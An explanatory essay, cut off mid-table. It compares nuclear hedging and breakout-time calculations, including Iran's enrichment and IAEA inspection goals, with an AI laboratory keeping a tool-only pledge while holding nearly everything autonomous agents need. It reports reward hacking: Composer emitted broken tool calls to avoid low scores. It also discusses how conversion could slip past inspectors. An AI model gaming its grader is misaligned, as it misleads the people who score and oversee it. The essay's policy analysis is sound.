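# Latency and rapid breakout from tool-only AI to autonomous agents

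## What hedging, thresholds and tool-only commitments are

Rapid breakout is a strategy for a company or government that has promised to build AI only as a tool. This promise, called a tool-only commitment, could be a public pledge, a law or a treaty. It would allow AI systems that answer or assist on request but rule out autonomous agents, which plan and carry out long sequences of actions towards a goal with little human direction. A party following the strategy technically keeps its promise while openly gathering almost everything an autonomous agent needs, so that it could have one within days of deciding to. The concepts for analysing this strategy come from the study of nuclear weapons, because several states have spent years close to having a bomb without building one.

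A hypothetical laboratory following the strategy might offer the public a powerful model that answers one request at a time, with a person reading each answer before anyone acts on it. Its engineers would maintain software that lets the model take a few steps in a row on approved tasks. The laboratory would also have thousands of simulated workplaces where a model can practise, which it would use to improve the answers. Its data centre would have spare chips. An inspector would find no violation because no autonomous agent runs there, but agents could be at work a week after the director asked for them. No tool-only treaty exists, and there is no public record of anyone following the strategy under a lesser commitment. The one-week figure is an engineering assumption that may be wrong.

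### The parts of an agent

A modern AI model is a neural network, which contains billions or trillions of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights repeatedly until the network scores well on some task. A language model is first trained to predict text. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, and can teach it to answer helpfully, to reason at length before answering, or to operate other software. Much of post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. These attempts take place in a simulated setting called a training environment. For example, an environment might contain a copy of a faulty program. The model edits the files, the environment runs tests, and the score is the share of tests that pass.

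On its own, a model turns an input into an output and stops. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it memory, tools and a loop. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a description of the situation. The model replies with an action, such as a command to open a file, and the scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the record and prompts the model for the next action. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AI that outdoes people at nearly everything, Aguirre (2025) compares a bare model to a person who must produce words at a fixed rate, with no pause to think and no tools. Aguirre says developers lift those limits by adding tools such as web search, building scaffolds that link several copies of a model, and retraining the model to use both well. A simple loop takes little code, but retraining matters because a model that has never practised long tasks can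 go astray after a few dozen steps.

### Latency, hedging and the threshold

In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Levite and Dalton (2026) use the word latency only for the unintended accumulation of capabilities that could help build a nuclear weapon. A country with a large civilian nuclear industry, for example, acquires reactors, physicists and perhaps a uranium enrichment plant. They define hedging as a state's choice to develop the capabilities to build nuclear weapons but hold back from building them for the time being. A threshold state has taken hedging almost as far as it goes, and could have at least one nuclear explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build one.

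Levite and Dalton compare these positions to stages of a climb. On the lower paths, casual hikers look the same as people heading for the summit. The first cliffs require equipment and skill, which a climber has to acquire deliberately. The threshold is a base camp just short of the peak, where a climber can stay for a long time, though staying has drawbacks and the climber is under pressure to go up or down.

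Many writers treat latency and hedging as the same thing. South Korean politicians who call for "nuclear latency", for instance, openly mean a capability to develop weapons, which is hedging on the narrower definition. The idea that hedging is a strategy of its own, not just a pause on the way to the bomb, goes back to *Never Say Never Again* (Levite, 2002). Levite asked why the dozens of nuclear-armed states forecast in the 1960s had never appeared. Part of his answer was that many governments had reversed course, held back or hedged.

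Hedging differs from latency in intent, which is hard to infer from equipment. Japan has had the means to separate plutonium since the 1970s and could probably build a weapon within months, yet Levite and Dalton find little public evidence of an active plan. Analysts have often been too suspicious. Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, argues that intelligence analysts attributed a wish for weapons to governments that had little or none, because the analysts failed to consider other motives for the same activity. Intent would be even harder to infer with AI, because a training environment full of faulty programs improves both coding assistants and autonomous agents, so owning one is very weak evidence of hedging. Levite and Dalton expect a threshold state to have a plan for rapid conversion and an idea of how to exploit its position. A laboratory's written conversion plan, or a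 rehearsal of one, would be much better evidence of hedging than its stock of components.

A state can be even closer to the bomb, in a position that specialists describe as "a screwdriver turn away". India and Pakistan were in this position in the 1990s, when they needed only hours or days to assemble a weapon. Levite and Dalton hold that a state with finished cores and components has already passed the threshold. Judged only by time, a laboratory one week from autonomous agents is therefore more like Pakistan in the 1990s than Japan today.

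Breakout is an open or quickly noticed dash from permitted capabilities to the prohibited product. Sneak-out is the same move in secret, and usually takes longer. Four intervals decide whether either succeeds:

- Conversion time (C) runs from the decision to convert until a working autonomous agent exists.
- Payoff time (P) is the further time the agents must run before they yield the advantage sought.
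- Detection time (D) runs from the decision until other parties know of it with enough confidence to act.
- Response time (R) runs from detection until their action takes effect.

Other parties can stop the agents from coming into existence only if D + R < C. They can still deny the advantage if D + R < C + P. When C is a week, few governments could meet the first condition, so whether they can deny the advantage depends largely on P, the time the agents must work before they change anything important.

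### What a tool-only commitment would promise

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. His example, in a passage that a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which is far better than a person at planning routes but only displays the route and leaves the driving to the user. *Tools versus agents*, a response to the critique, gives Karnofsky's definitions of the two. Both first calculate which action would score best on some measure, given the available data. A tool then reports that action in a form that a person can study, while an agent executes it.

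The hard part is the first step, which the two have in common. A year earlier, Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped to create Skype, had pointed out in emails with Karnofsky (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011) that someone could therefore attach a "trivial" master program to a machine that only predicts. The program would keep asking the machine for the best next step towards a goal and carrying out the answer. Karnofsky replied that connecting a car to Google Maps in this way was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

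In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern (2016) thought it extremely tempting to turn tool AIs into agents. One of his arguments is economic. If people account for a share h of a process's time, even infinitely fast machines can speed it up by a factor of at most 1/h. If people take half the time, the limit is a factor of two. As the machines improve, the human share of the remaining time rises, and so does the gain from removing the humans. Gwern also argued that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose its own data and experiments learns more efficiently. He adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always act as a tool by refraining from acting.

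That proof assumes an agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it doesn't show how large the difference is, which a government considering a commitment would badly want to know. The economic argument has held up better. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. Gwern acknowledges that regulation and fear of disaster may slow the shift to agents. Even so, parties to a tool-only commitment would know they were giving up something valuable every day.

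Two proposals from early 2025 come closest to describing what such a commitment would permit. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called Scientist AI. One part generates theories to explain data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, with an estimate of how probable each answer is. Bengio and colleagues want it to help human scientists, to assist research on building more powerful AI safely, and to act as a guardrail by estimating the harm that an agent's proposed action might do. The last use assumes that somebody has built agents. They also concede that a bad actor could turn the system into an agent, as in Tallinn's master program, by asking it what to do and feeding back the observations that follow each action. How much work this would take is a separate question.

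The design has since changed. LawZero, the nonprofit where a team under Bengio develops it, published a mathematical framework in July 2026. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (LawZero, 2026) describes the result as an AI that makes honest predictions without pursuing goals of its own. Bengio has also softened the contrast with agents. When the interviewer Rob Wiblin asked whether the approach was more consistent with agency than people had appreciated, Bengio agreed and said he could have communicated it better.

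Aguirre's essay is more about law than design. His "Tool AI" covers any system that does not combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, so it includes some agents, provided they are narrow and controllable. Developers of systems that combine all three would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even without fault, unless they showed that the system was weak, narrow or passive. They would have to register a system strong in two of the three properties before training it, and get a safety case approved before releasing it. For a system strong in all three, they would need official approval before training began. Aguirre would ban any system that used more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training, or more than 10²⁰ per second in use, until an international agreement raised the cap. The Keep the Future Human campaign continues to promote Tool AI on this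 basis.

Neither proposal is a strict tool-only commitment. A strict one would allow systems like Bengio's predictor, enforce its limits through something like Aguirre's licences, and include a flat promise to build no autonomous agents.

### A boundary of degree

A tool-only commitment needs a definition of autonomy, but there is no natural point at which a system becomes autonomous. Aguirre describes a spectrum from passive tools to autonomous agents. Bengio and colleagues say agency depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the actions open to a system. In their example, a person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but have no affordances. People drafting a rule would probably use criteria that an inspector can check: how long a system may work unsupervised, which actions it may take, and which of them need a person's approval.

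Few people would call a coding assistant an autonomous agent if it could work for only five minutes, edit files in a single folder and change nothing without a person's consent. Most people would if it had eight hours, an internet connection and a payment account, and needed approval only for the finished product. The weights and the scaffold could be identical in both cases. Wherever the line between them is drawn, a laboratory just within the limit already has nearly everything it needs to exceed it. For example, a rule that permits thirty minutes of unsupervised work also lets a laboratory develop most of what sixty minutes requires.

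Human approval is the least dependable of these limits, because a person can approve hundreds of requests without reading them. Gwern saw signs of this in the American drone programme, where operational pressure seemed to be turning human overseers into rubber stamps.

A rule might instead cover what someone could easily make a system do, as in Aguirre's scheme. To count as passive there, a system must be very limited in its ability to act without human control "even under modest modification". Strong autonomy likewise includes systems that people can easily adapt to perform many-step tasks. The hedging laboratory would comply with a rule about present behaviour, but its model may already count as autonomous under Aguirre's wording. If so, the strategy would fail at the first inspection.

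Aguirre acknowledges in a footnote that the stricter wording has a drawback, because it may be hard to create a very general and capable intelligence that nobody can easily turn autonomous. He suggests deliberately training models to plan poorly or to avoid questions about what to do. If neither works, the rule would prohibit many of the general-purpose tools the commitment was meant to preserve, and negotiators would face strong pressure to relax it.

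Nuclear negotiators faced similar pressure and gave way. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids states without nuclear weapons to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, but does not define those words. Levite and Dalton explain that many governments would renounce the bomb only if they could still build one in an emergency and could withdraw from the treaty at ninety days' notice. A state can therefore reach the threshold without breaking the treaty.

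### Where a commitment would begin

In March 2025 Aguirre wrote that autonomy still lagged behind AI systems' other abilities, although companies had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". Autonomy has since caught up a good deal. The leading models of late 2026 routinely work as agents. Given a goal, they write and run code, search the web and continue for hours without a person directing each step. Several companies sell such systems, and thousands of engineers know how to build them.

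A treaty signed now could oblige those companies to switch their agents off, but their engineers would still know how the agents work. Every signatory with a leading laboratory would therefore start in a state of latency, however sincere its intentions, whereas most states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty had never built a bomb.

The starting position for a breakout would also change during a ban. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that language models used as tools would accelerate agents once agents arrived. Its author considered restricting agents and promoting tools, but then suggested the reverse, so that agents would appear before the stock of planning ability grew too large. That advice is out of date, but the overhang would start growing again once a ban took effect. Tool models would legally keep improving, so each year of compliance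 would leave every party with a better model to convert into an agent.

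## How breakout time is calculated for nuclear programmes

When a country enriches uranium for a power station, analysts can calculate how much of the work on a bomb it has already done and how long the rest would take. They usually calculate breakout time, which is how long the country would need in an all-out effort to produce enough material for its first weapon. Breakout time is only the first part of C, the conversion time, because the country would still have to build the weapon. JINSA (2022), an American advocacy group critical of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, lists four factors that set breakout time: the stock of enriched uranium, its level of enrichment, the number of centrifuges and their efficiency.

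### From natural uranium to bomb material

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. The physicist John Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that most power reactors run best on uranium with about 5% uranium-235, while weapon designers prefer more than 90% and often 93%. To raise the proportion of uranium-235, an enrichment plant feeds uranium hexafluoride gas into centrifuges that spin at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so plants link hundreds or thousands in a chain. Enriched product comes out of one end and depleted waste, called tails, out of the other.

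The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, calls a bomb's worth of material a "significant quantity". This is the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For highly enriched uranium, meaning 20% or more, it is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235, which is 26.9 kg of uranium at 93% enrichment. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. Both quantities allow for manufacturing losses.

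Analysts measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). Suppose a plant turns a mass F of feed into a mass P of product and a mass T of tails, and that the shares of uranium-235 in them are f, p and t. No uranium disappears, so the feed needed is

F = P × (p − t) / (f − t)

and the tails are T = F − P. The separative work is

SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x)).

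The function V measures how well sorted a mixture is. It is zero when the two isotopes are present in equal amounts, and it rises as the mixture approaches pure uranium-235 or pure uranium-238. Separative work is therefore the total increase in sorting between what enters the plant and what leaves it.

Holdren assumes natural uranium at 0.7%, a product at 93% and tails at 0.3%. On these assumptions, producing one significant quantity takes 6,230 kg of feed and leaves 6,203 kg of tails. V is 2.225 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.885 for the feed, so the work required is about 5,420 SWU. The same formula shows how much of that work has already been done in uranium enriched to each of three levels that matter in Iran's case.

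| Starting material | Uranium needed for one significant quantity | Work already done | Work remaining | Share done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.7%) | 6,230 kg | 0 SWU | 5,420 SWU | 0% |
| 3.67% | 739 kg | 3,490 SWU | 1,930 SWU | 64% |
| 20% | 126 kg | 4,890 SWU | 530 SWU | 90% |
| 60% | 42 kg | 5,280 SWU | 140 SWU | 97% |

Most of the enrichment work comes early because there is so much uranium-238 to remove at first. The centrifuges must process more than six tonnes of natural uranium to reach 3.67%, but only 42 kg of 60% uranium to reach 93%. Tails usually contain 0.2% to 0.4% uranium-235, and varying the assumed figure within that range changes each stage's share of the work by only a couple of percentage points.

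A country that makes ordinary reactor fuel has therefore done about two thirds of the enrichment work for any bomb it might later make from that fuel. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows this work. Levite and Dalton point out that the treaty's safeguards put no limit on producing or stockpiling weapons-usable material, provided that the country declares it and accepts inspection.

A country can shorten that stretch further by wasting material. If it started from uranium enriched to 60% and left 20% uranium-235 in the tails instead of 0.3%, the remaining work would fall from about 140 SWU to 74, but it would need 7 kg more feed. A large stock of enriched uranium can therefore partly substitute for centrifuges.

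Analysts convert work into time by dividing the SWU required by the number of centrifuges times the annual output of each. Holdren estimates that Iran's oldest type delivers 0.8 to 1 SWU a year and its newest 6 to 10, while a typical modern commercial machine in the United States or Europe delivers 50. Fuelling one large power reactor takes about 2,900 of those commercial machines. The same machines could instead enrich enough uranium for roughly fifteen to thirty bombs a year, depending on the design.

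### How the 2015 deal held breakout time near a year

Before an interim agreement in 2013, Iran was operating more than 10,000 IR-1s, its oldest centrifuges, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program*. It also had enough uranium enriched to 3.67% to make about six bombs after further enrichment. With that much feed available, producing one significant quantity would have taken 1,930 SWU, which 10,000 IR-1s could supply in 2.3 to 2.9 months. The Washington Institute puts the usual estimate for the period before the 2015 deal at two to three months.

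American negotiators had instructions to raise Iran's breakout time to one year and keep it there for at least a decade, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). Under the deal, for fifteen years Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride gas. For ten years it could enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges, all IR-1s.

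Under these limits, the formula gives a breakout time of about one year. The 300 kg of gas contains about 203 kg of uranium, just over a quarter of the feed needed for one significant quantity. Iran would have had to enrich the rest from natural uranium, bringing the total work to about 4,470 SWU. At 0.8 to 1 SWU each a year, 5,060 centrifuges would have needed 11 to 13 months.

Neither cap could have done this alone. Breakout would have taken about five months with 5,060 centrifuges but unlimited uranium at 3.67%, and about six months with the small stock but 10,000 centrifuges. Defense One notes that negotiators could hold breakout time steady by relaxing one cap and tightening another, for example by allowing more uranium but fewer centrifuges.

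The level of enrichment can mislead, because a cap on the stock can keep a country far from a weapon even when its material is well advanced. Each kilogram of Iran's permitted uranium had received 64% of the work needed to turn it into bomb material, but the stock was so small that Iran had completed only about 18% of the work for a first bomb.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed for a breakout time of one year, but the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2024) points out that the deal's text does not explicitly require any timeline. The one-year figure followed from the deal's caps and from assumptions about how well the centrifuges worked. For instance, the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* notes that Iran could keep 6,104 IR-1 centrifuges installed but use only 5,060 to enrich uranium. With all 6,104 running, the simple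 formula gives 9 to 11 months, though it leaves out the time needed to set them up.

The year was meant to leave time for detection and response. JINSA argues that a breakout time below two months could make it hard for the United States and its partners to detect a dash for a bomb and respond effectively. Ernest Moniz, a physicist and the US energy secretary during the negotiations, wrote that the verification system would give early indication of such a dash. In the notation used earlier, the caps lengthened C and inspections shortened D, the detection time. The deal needed both to keep D + R below C.

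### From a year to less than a week

The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits in 2019. Iran built more efficient centrifuges and enriched uranium first to 20% and then to 60%. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's top policy official, told Congress that Iran could produce material for a bomb in about 12 days. In 2018 it would have needed 12 months, according to the International Business Times' *Iran Can Make Material For One Nuclear Bomb In Just 12 Days*. By May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran would probably need less than a week, as the congressional news site Legis1 reports.

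Iran's calculated breakout time in June 2025 was very short. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, enough for about ten significant quantities at 42 kg each. Holdren puts Iran's enrichment capacity at the time at 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year, more than ten times what the deal had allowed. At that rate, the last 140 SWU would have taken less than a day on paper. In practice it would have taken longer, because engineers would have had to connect the right machines and fill them with gas, and they could not have used every centrifuge in the country on so little material.

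Over about six years, Iran cut the remaining enrichment time from a year to days, mostly in plants that inspectors visited. This did not require a decision to build a bomb. According to the Congressional Research Service, US intelligence assessed in 2025 that Iran was not building one, and had long held that its weapons programme stopped in 2003. Other governments could tell from inspections how close Iran was, but inspections did not by themselves lengthen the enrichment time.

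### Iran's material and inspectors' access in late 2026

Nobody outside Iran can now calculate its breakout time with confidence, because they lack the inputs. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025, which damaged or destroyed the three enrichment plants known to be operating. A second round of attacks began in February 2026. In its June report, the IAEA wrote that it could give no information on the current size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium stock. It also could not count the centrifuges, because since February 2021 it had had no access to the workshops that make and test them.

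The situation had barely changed by November. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany complained to the IAEA's board that the agency had lost track of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. Iran now ties the inspectors' return to a wider agreement, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026).

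Iran also has a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, that inspectors have never seen. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025 and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex. Uranium enriched to 20% and 60% was stored in tunnels at Isfahan before the attacks, and satellite images in early 2026 showed regular vehicle traffic around their entrance.

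Holdren calls the current breakout time "impossible to say" but works through a scenario in which Iran can recover a quarter of its 60% stock and has 1% of its former centrifuges, about 200 machines with a combined output of 1,000 SWU a year. Iran could then produce about 70 kg of 93% uranium, enough for three weapons, in four and a half months. The first significant quantity would take about seven weeks. The attacks may have destroyed most of the equipment, but if the stock survives, 97% of the enrichment work on it has already been done.

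### Conversion times and inspection goals

Inspectors who want to catch a diversion in time need to know how quickly a state could turn the missing material into parts for a bomb. The IAEA publishes estimates, which it calls conversion times:

- 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal;
- 1 to 3 weeks for their oxides and other compounds, or for mixtures and scrap containing them;
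- 1 to 3 months for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel;
- 3 to 12 months for natural or low-enriched uranium and for thorium.

The agency's term is narrower than conversion time as defined earlier, because it covers only making the finished metal components, not moving the material to the workshop or assembling the device. It also assumes that the facilities exist and that engineers have rehearsed the process with substitute materials and have built and tested the non-nuclear parts. A laboratory that has its scaffold, environments and chips in place before it decides to build agents would be in much the same position.

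Under the traditional inspection criteria, the agency makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that any state might have the necessary workshops, because it cannot rule this out. Acquisition path analysis, a newer planning method, identifies the technically plausible routes to a bomb in a particular state. Neither method requires a judgement about whether the state intends to build one, so inspectors can plan a schedule without settling that question first.

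The estimates help determine timeliness goals, which set how soon inspectors should be able to detect that a significant quantity is missing. The traditional goals are one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that have not been in a reactor, three months for those materials in irradiated fuel, and one year for natural and low-enriched uranium. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains the principle that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The agency may accept longer intervals in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

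For the most dangerous materials, inspection goals are poorly matched to conversion times. A state could turn highly enriched uranium metal into components in 7 to 10 days, well inside the one-month goal. If it began just after an inspection, it could finish before the next one even if the inspectors kept to schedule. Iran's uranium enriched to 60% was hexafluoride gas, a compound, so the one-month goal would apply. Inspectors last had access to it about eighteen months ago.

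### What the single number leaves out

Breakout time measures one ingredient. Levite and Dalton list five attributes of a threshold capability:

1. Fissile material, meaning the highly enriched uranium or plutonium for the core.
2. Weaponisation, the ability to design and build a warhead that sets off a chain reaction on demand.
3. Delivery, usually an aircraft or missile that can carry the warhead and detonate it on target.
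4. Militarisation, which includes trained units, secure storage, targeting and a chain of command.
5. Policy and strategy, including a plan to move quickly to production and a way to exploit the position in the meantime.

Analysts concentrate on fissile material because it is a bottleneck, is relatively easy to observe and can be measured in kilograms. International oversight reinforces this focus, since the IAEA's remit covers nuclear material and related activities, and no international body has a formal mandate to check the other four attributes.

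A state can be well ahead on one attribute and behind on another. In 2024, Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, compared building a weapon to building a car, and said that Iran had made the engine and the gearbox but that each had its own purpose. A state with near-weapons-grade uranium and no warhead design might produce a crude device quickly but take a long time to produce a usable weapon. A state with a finished warhead and a suitable missile but no uranium would have a long breakout time, yet could field a weapon almost as soon as it had the material.

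Turning fissile material into a weapon can take much longer than breakout time. Holdren reports respectable estimates of a month to a year for making a weapon once the material is in hand. In March 2023, when the estimate for producing the fissile material was under two weeks, American officials estimated that Iran would need several months to make an actual weapon, although the Congressional Research Service says the assumptions behind that figure are unclear. The resulting device might not be deliverable. Iran could in principle make a bomb from its 60% uranium without enriching it further, but a version with the full yield of an ordinary first-generation weapon would be too heavy for a missile.

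Breakout time also depends on which material and machines a country uses, and the standard calculation assumes it uses all the known ones. Defense One notes that Iran would take much longer if it relied only on secret sites. A very short breakout time therefore describes the fastest route, which a government may reject because it is also the most visible.

Some analysts instead look for a telltale activity, such as preparation for a nuclear test, but this has also been a poor indicator. In 1977 American and Soviet intelligence discovered a test site that South Africa was preparing in the Kalahari, before the country had produced any highly enriched uranium. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but probably did not start making weapons until the late 1980s or early 1990s. Brazil dug two test shafts and never used them.

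Assessors inside and outside a programme also tend to make different mistakes. Insiders know the state of the equipment, but in a first programme they have never assembled a complete weapon, so they may underestimate the difficulties. They may also be unaware of foreign sabotage, and they have reasons to please their superiors. Levite and Dalton cite Iraqi scientists who apparently promised Saddam Hussein faster progress than was technically possible. The engineers at a hedging laboratory could likewise underestimate the difficulties if they had tested each component but never carried out a full conversion. Their one-week estimate would then be too short, and the director might not find out until after the decision.

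Outsiders estimating breakout time usually come from countries that built their own weapons decades ago. They may assume that another state would want the same reliability and run the same tests, and so overestimate how long it would take. They may also overestimate how much sabotage has slowed the programme. Even close allies who share intelligence can disagree. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* attributes differences between American and Israeli assessments of Iran to the two countries' doctrines, assumptions and tolerance of risk. Political leaders may then emphasise or downplay the estimate to suit a policy they already favour.

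## The agent components that a tool-only commitment would permit

Products that a tool-only commitment allows need nearly everything a laboratory preparing to build autonomous agents would have: a capable base model, training in reasoning and tool use, training environments with automatic graders, scaffolds, records of long tasks, computing power, and engineers who have built agents before. This stock is more varied than that of an enrichment plant, where an inspector can weigh the uranium and count the centrifuges.

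The coding assistant from the earlier example, which has a five-minute limit and needs a programmer's consent, complies with the commitment. Yet its developer would have most of what an agent requires.

### The model and its training

The assistant needs the best base model its developer can train, because it has to understand unfamiliar programs and vague requests. An agent could start from the same weights. The assistant also needs post-training that teaches it to reason before answering, write working code, and call tools such as search. An agent needs those skills too, plus practice at following a plan for hundreds of steps and recovering from its own mistakes.

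Summarising is one skill that matters mainly for long tasks. A model can read only so much text at once, so on a long job it has to condense its own record and continue from the summary. Cursor, a company that sells coding software, explains in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) how it trained a model to do this. An attempt at a task could include several summaries, and the final score applied to the summaries as well as the work, so training discouraged summaries that lost important details.

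Composer 2 is an agent, so a tool-only commitment would forbid it. Cursor built it by further training Kimi K2.5, a general-purpose model with public weights. The training raised the model's score from 36.0% to 61.3% on Cursor's own benchmark, and from 47.3% to 61.7% on Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line tasks. Kimi K2.5 could already do many agent tasks, so these gains measure specialisation. A model trained only to answer questions would probably have lower initial scores.

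Some developers now begin agent training well before post-training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open models whose developers added records of agent work as soon as they began training the models to handle longer texts. Much of this material came from pull requests, which are changes that programmers propose to a shared project. The team had a language model write the reasoning that might have led to each of about 21 million pull requests. The results read like an agent's working session, but all the code in them is real and public. An inspector who found these documents in a training set would have little reason to object, since the same documents would improve a coding assistant.

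### Environments and graders

To check whether the assistant's code works, a developer has to run it in a sandbox, an isolated computer where faulty code can do no harm. The sandbox also holds a copy of a software project and a set of tests, so it already contains most of a training environment. Prime Intellect, a company that runs a public exchange for environments, calls environments and agent evaluations "basically the same thing (dataset + harness + scoring rules)", where "harness" means scaffold. A case study in *Own Your Intelligence*, a Prime Intellect sales page, claims that one customer went from a benchmark to a training run with a single command.

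Cursor uses one platform for its product, its tests and its training. According to *Composer*, Cursor's announcement of an earlier model, engineers adapted the infrastructure they had built for customers' background agents because training required hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once. For Composer 2, they also ran a copy of the product's back end during training, so that the model trained with the tools it would later use. A tool-only company would have a smaller system, but it would have the same reasons to use one platform for all three purposes.

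The K2-Horizon team's method for building environments shows how little of the work is specific to agents:

1. Filters select pull requests that changed how a program works.
2. A language model rewrites each one as an assignment, without revealing the solution.
3. An AI agent installs the project in a sandbox and writes a grading script.
4. The team accepts the environment only if the script fails the original code and passes the human programmer's fix.
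5. Another model attempts the task, and a judge model reads the attempt for signs that the environment is broken.

About 64,000 environments passed these checks, and the team used the best 38,000 for reinforcement learning. A company that only wanted to test its coding assistant could follow all five steps.

Training needs a better grader than testing does, because a model in training will exploit any flaw that raises its score. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks it would probably fail, and so avoided a bad score. The K2-Horizon team made a different mistake, which was to put every project in a folder with the same name. The model kept looking for that folder in other environments, and its pass rate fell by 40% on tasks that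 did not name the right one. A hedging laboratory with many untried environments could expect to find similar faults after it began converting.

Long tasks are harder to justify under a tool-only commitment. The K2-Horizon team ran 908 coding tasks for up to four hours each and let a main agent delegate parts of the work to helpers. An assistant limited to five minutes has no obvious need for such environments, but the commitment itself might create a need. Under Aguirre's stricter wording, a developer would have to show that nobody could easily turn its model into an agent, and the natural test is to put the model in a four-hour environment and see how far it gets.

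### Scaffolds and records of work

The assistant's scaffold lets it read files, run tests and propose changes. An agent's scaffold does the same but allows more steps, requires less approval and may keep a memory between sessions. Some of these differences are just settings, which an engineer could change the day after an inspector checked them.

Customers' use of the assistant also produces records of what programmers ask for, which suggestions they keep and where they lose patience. Jackson and colleagues explain how Cursor turns billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read, into a training signal. Cursor can release an improved model as often as every five hours. When a company trains on its customers' sessions, an inspector can no longer clearly separate using a model from training it.

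Most of these sessions are short, but an agent needs examples of work that lasts for hours. The K2-Horizon team overcame a similar limit by replaying a project's pull requests as successive requests in one session. A model handled one request at a time, but the combined record was hundreds of thousands of tokens long. A five-minute limit on tools would therefore not stop a laboratory from combining short, permitted records into long ones.

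### Chips and engineers

The assistant's developer needs chips to train the model and to answer customers. Agents run on the same chips but may need more of them, first to practise during reinforcement learning and then to run many copies at once. Practice is hard to recognise from outside, because a model attempting a training task performs the same computation as a model answering a customer. Cursor had another company run Composer 2's practice attempts on clusters in the United States and Europe, where an inspector watching one cluster would mostly have seen a model writing code. Cursor sent the updated weights through ordinary cloud storage, in updates of only a few gigabytes each.

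Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a large cluster is a conspicuous industrial site that needs power, cooling and thousands of advanced chips. But the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programmes. To find out how it is being used, inspectors might ask for records that also reveal how the laboratory organises its most valuable work.

The engineers who maintain the assistant's sandboxes, graders and training software practise most of the skills needed to build agents. They might lack experience of keeping long training runs stable and of noticing when a model exploits flaws in its grader. This knowledge is already widespread. *OpenThoughts-Agent*, a 2026 project on training agents with public data, had contributors from more than two dozen institutions. Inspectors could interview a laboratory's staff, but a treaty could not remove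 what the staff know.

### Two dimensions of dual use

Governments have long tried to limit weapons that resemble civilian goods. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that two properties of a technology affect whether these efforts succeed. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how developers make it, how users deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends partly on its cost.

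Low distinguishability means inspectors have to look more closely. High integration makes close inspection dangerous, because inspectors may learn secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. A technology with both problems is in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where any inspection thorough enough to detect cheating would reveal too much.

They tested the theory on 24 weapons technologies. Some changed character over time, so the dataset contains 29 episodes, which they sort as follows.

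| Distinguishable | Highly integrated | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 2 | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970 |
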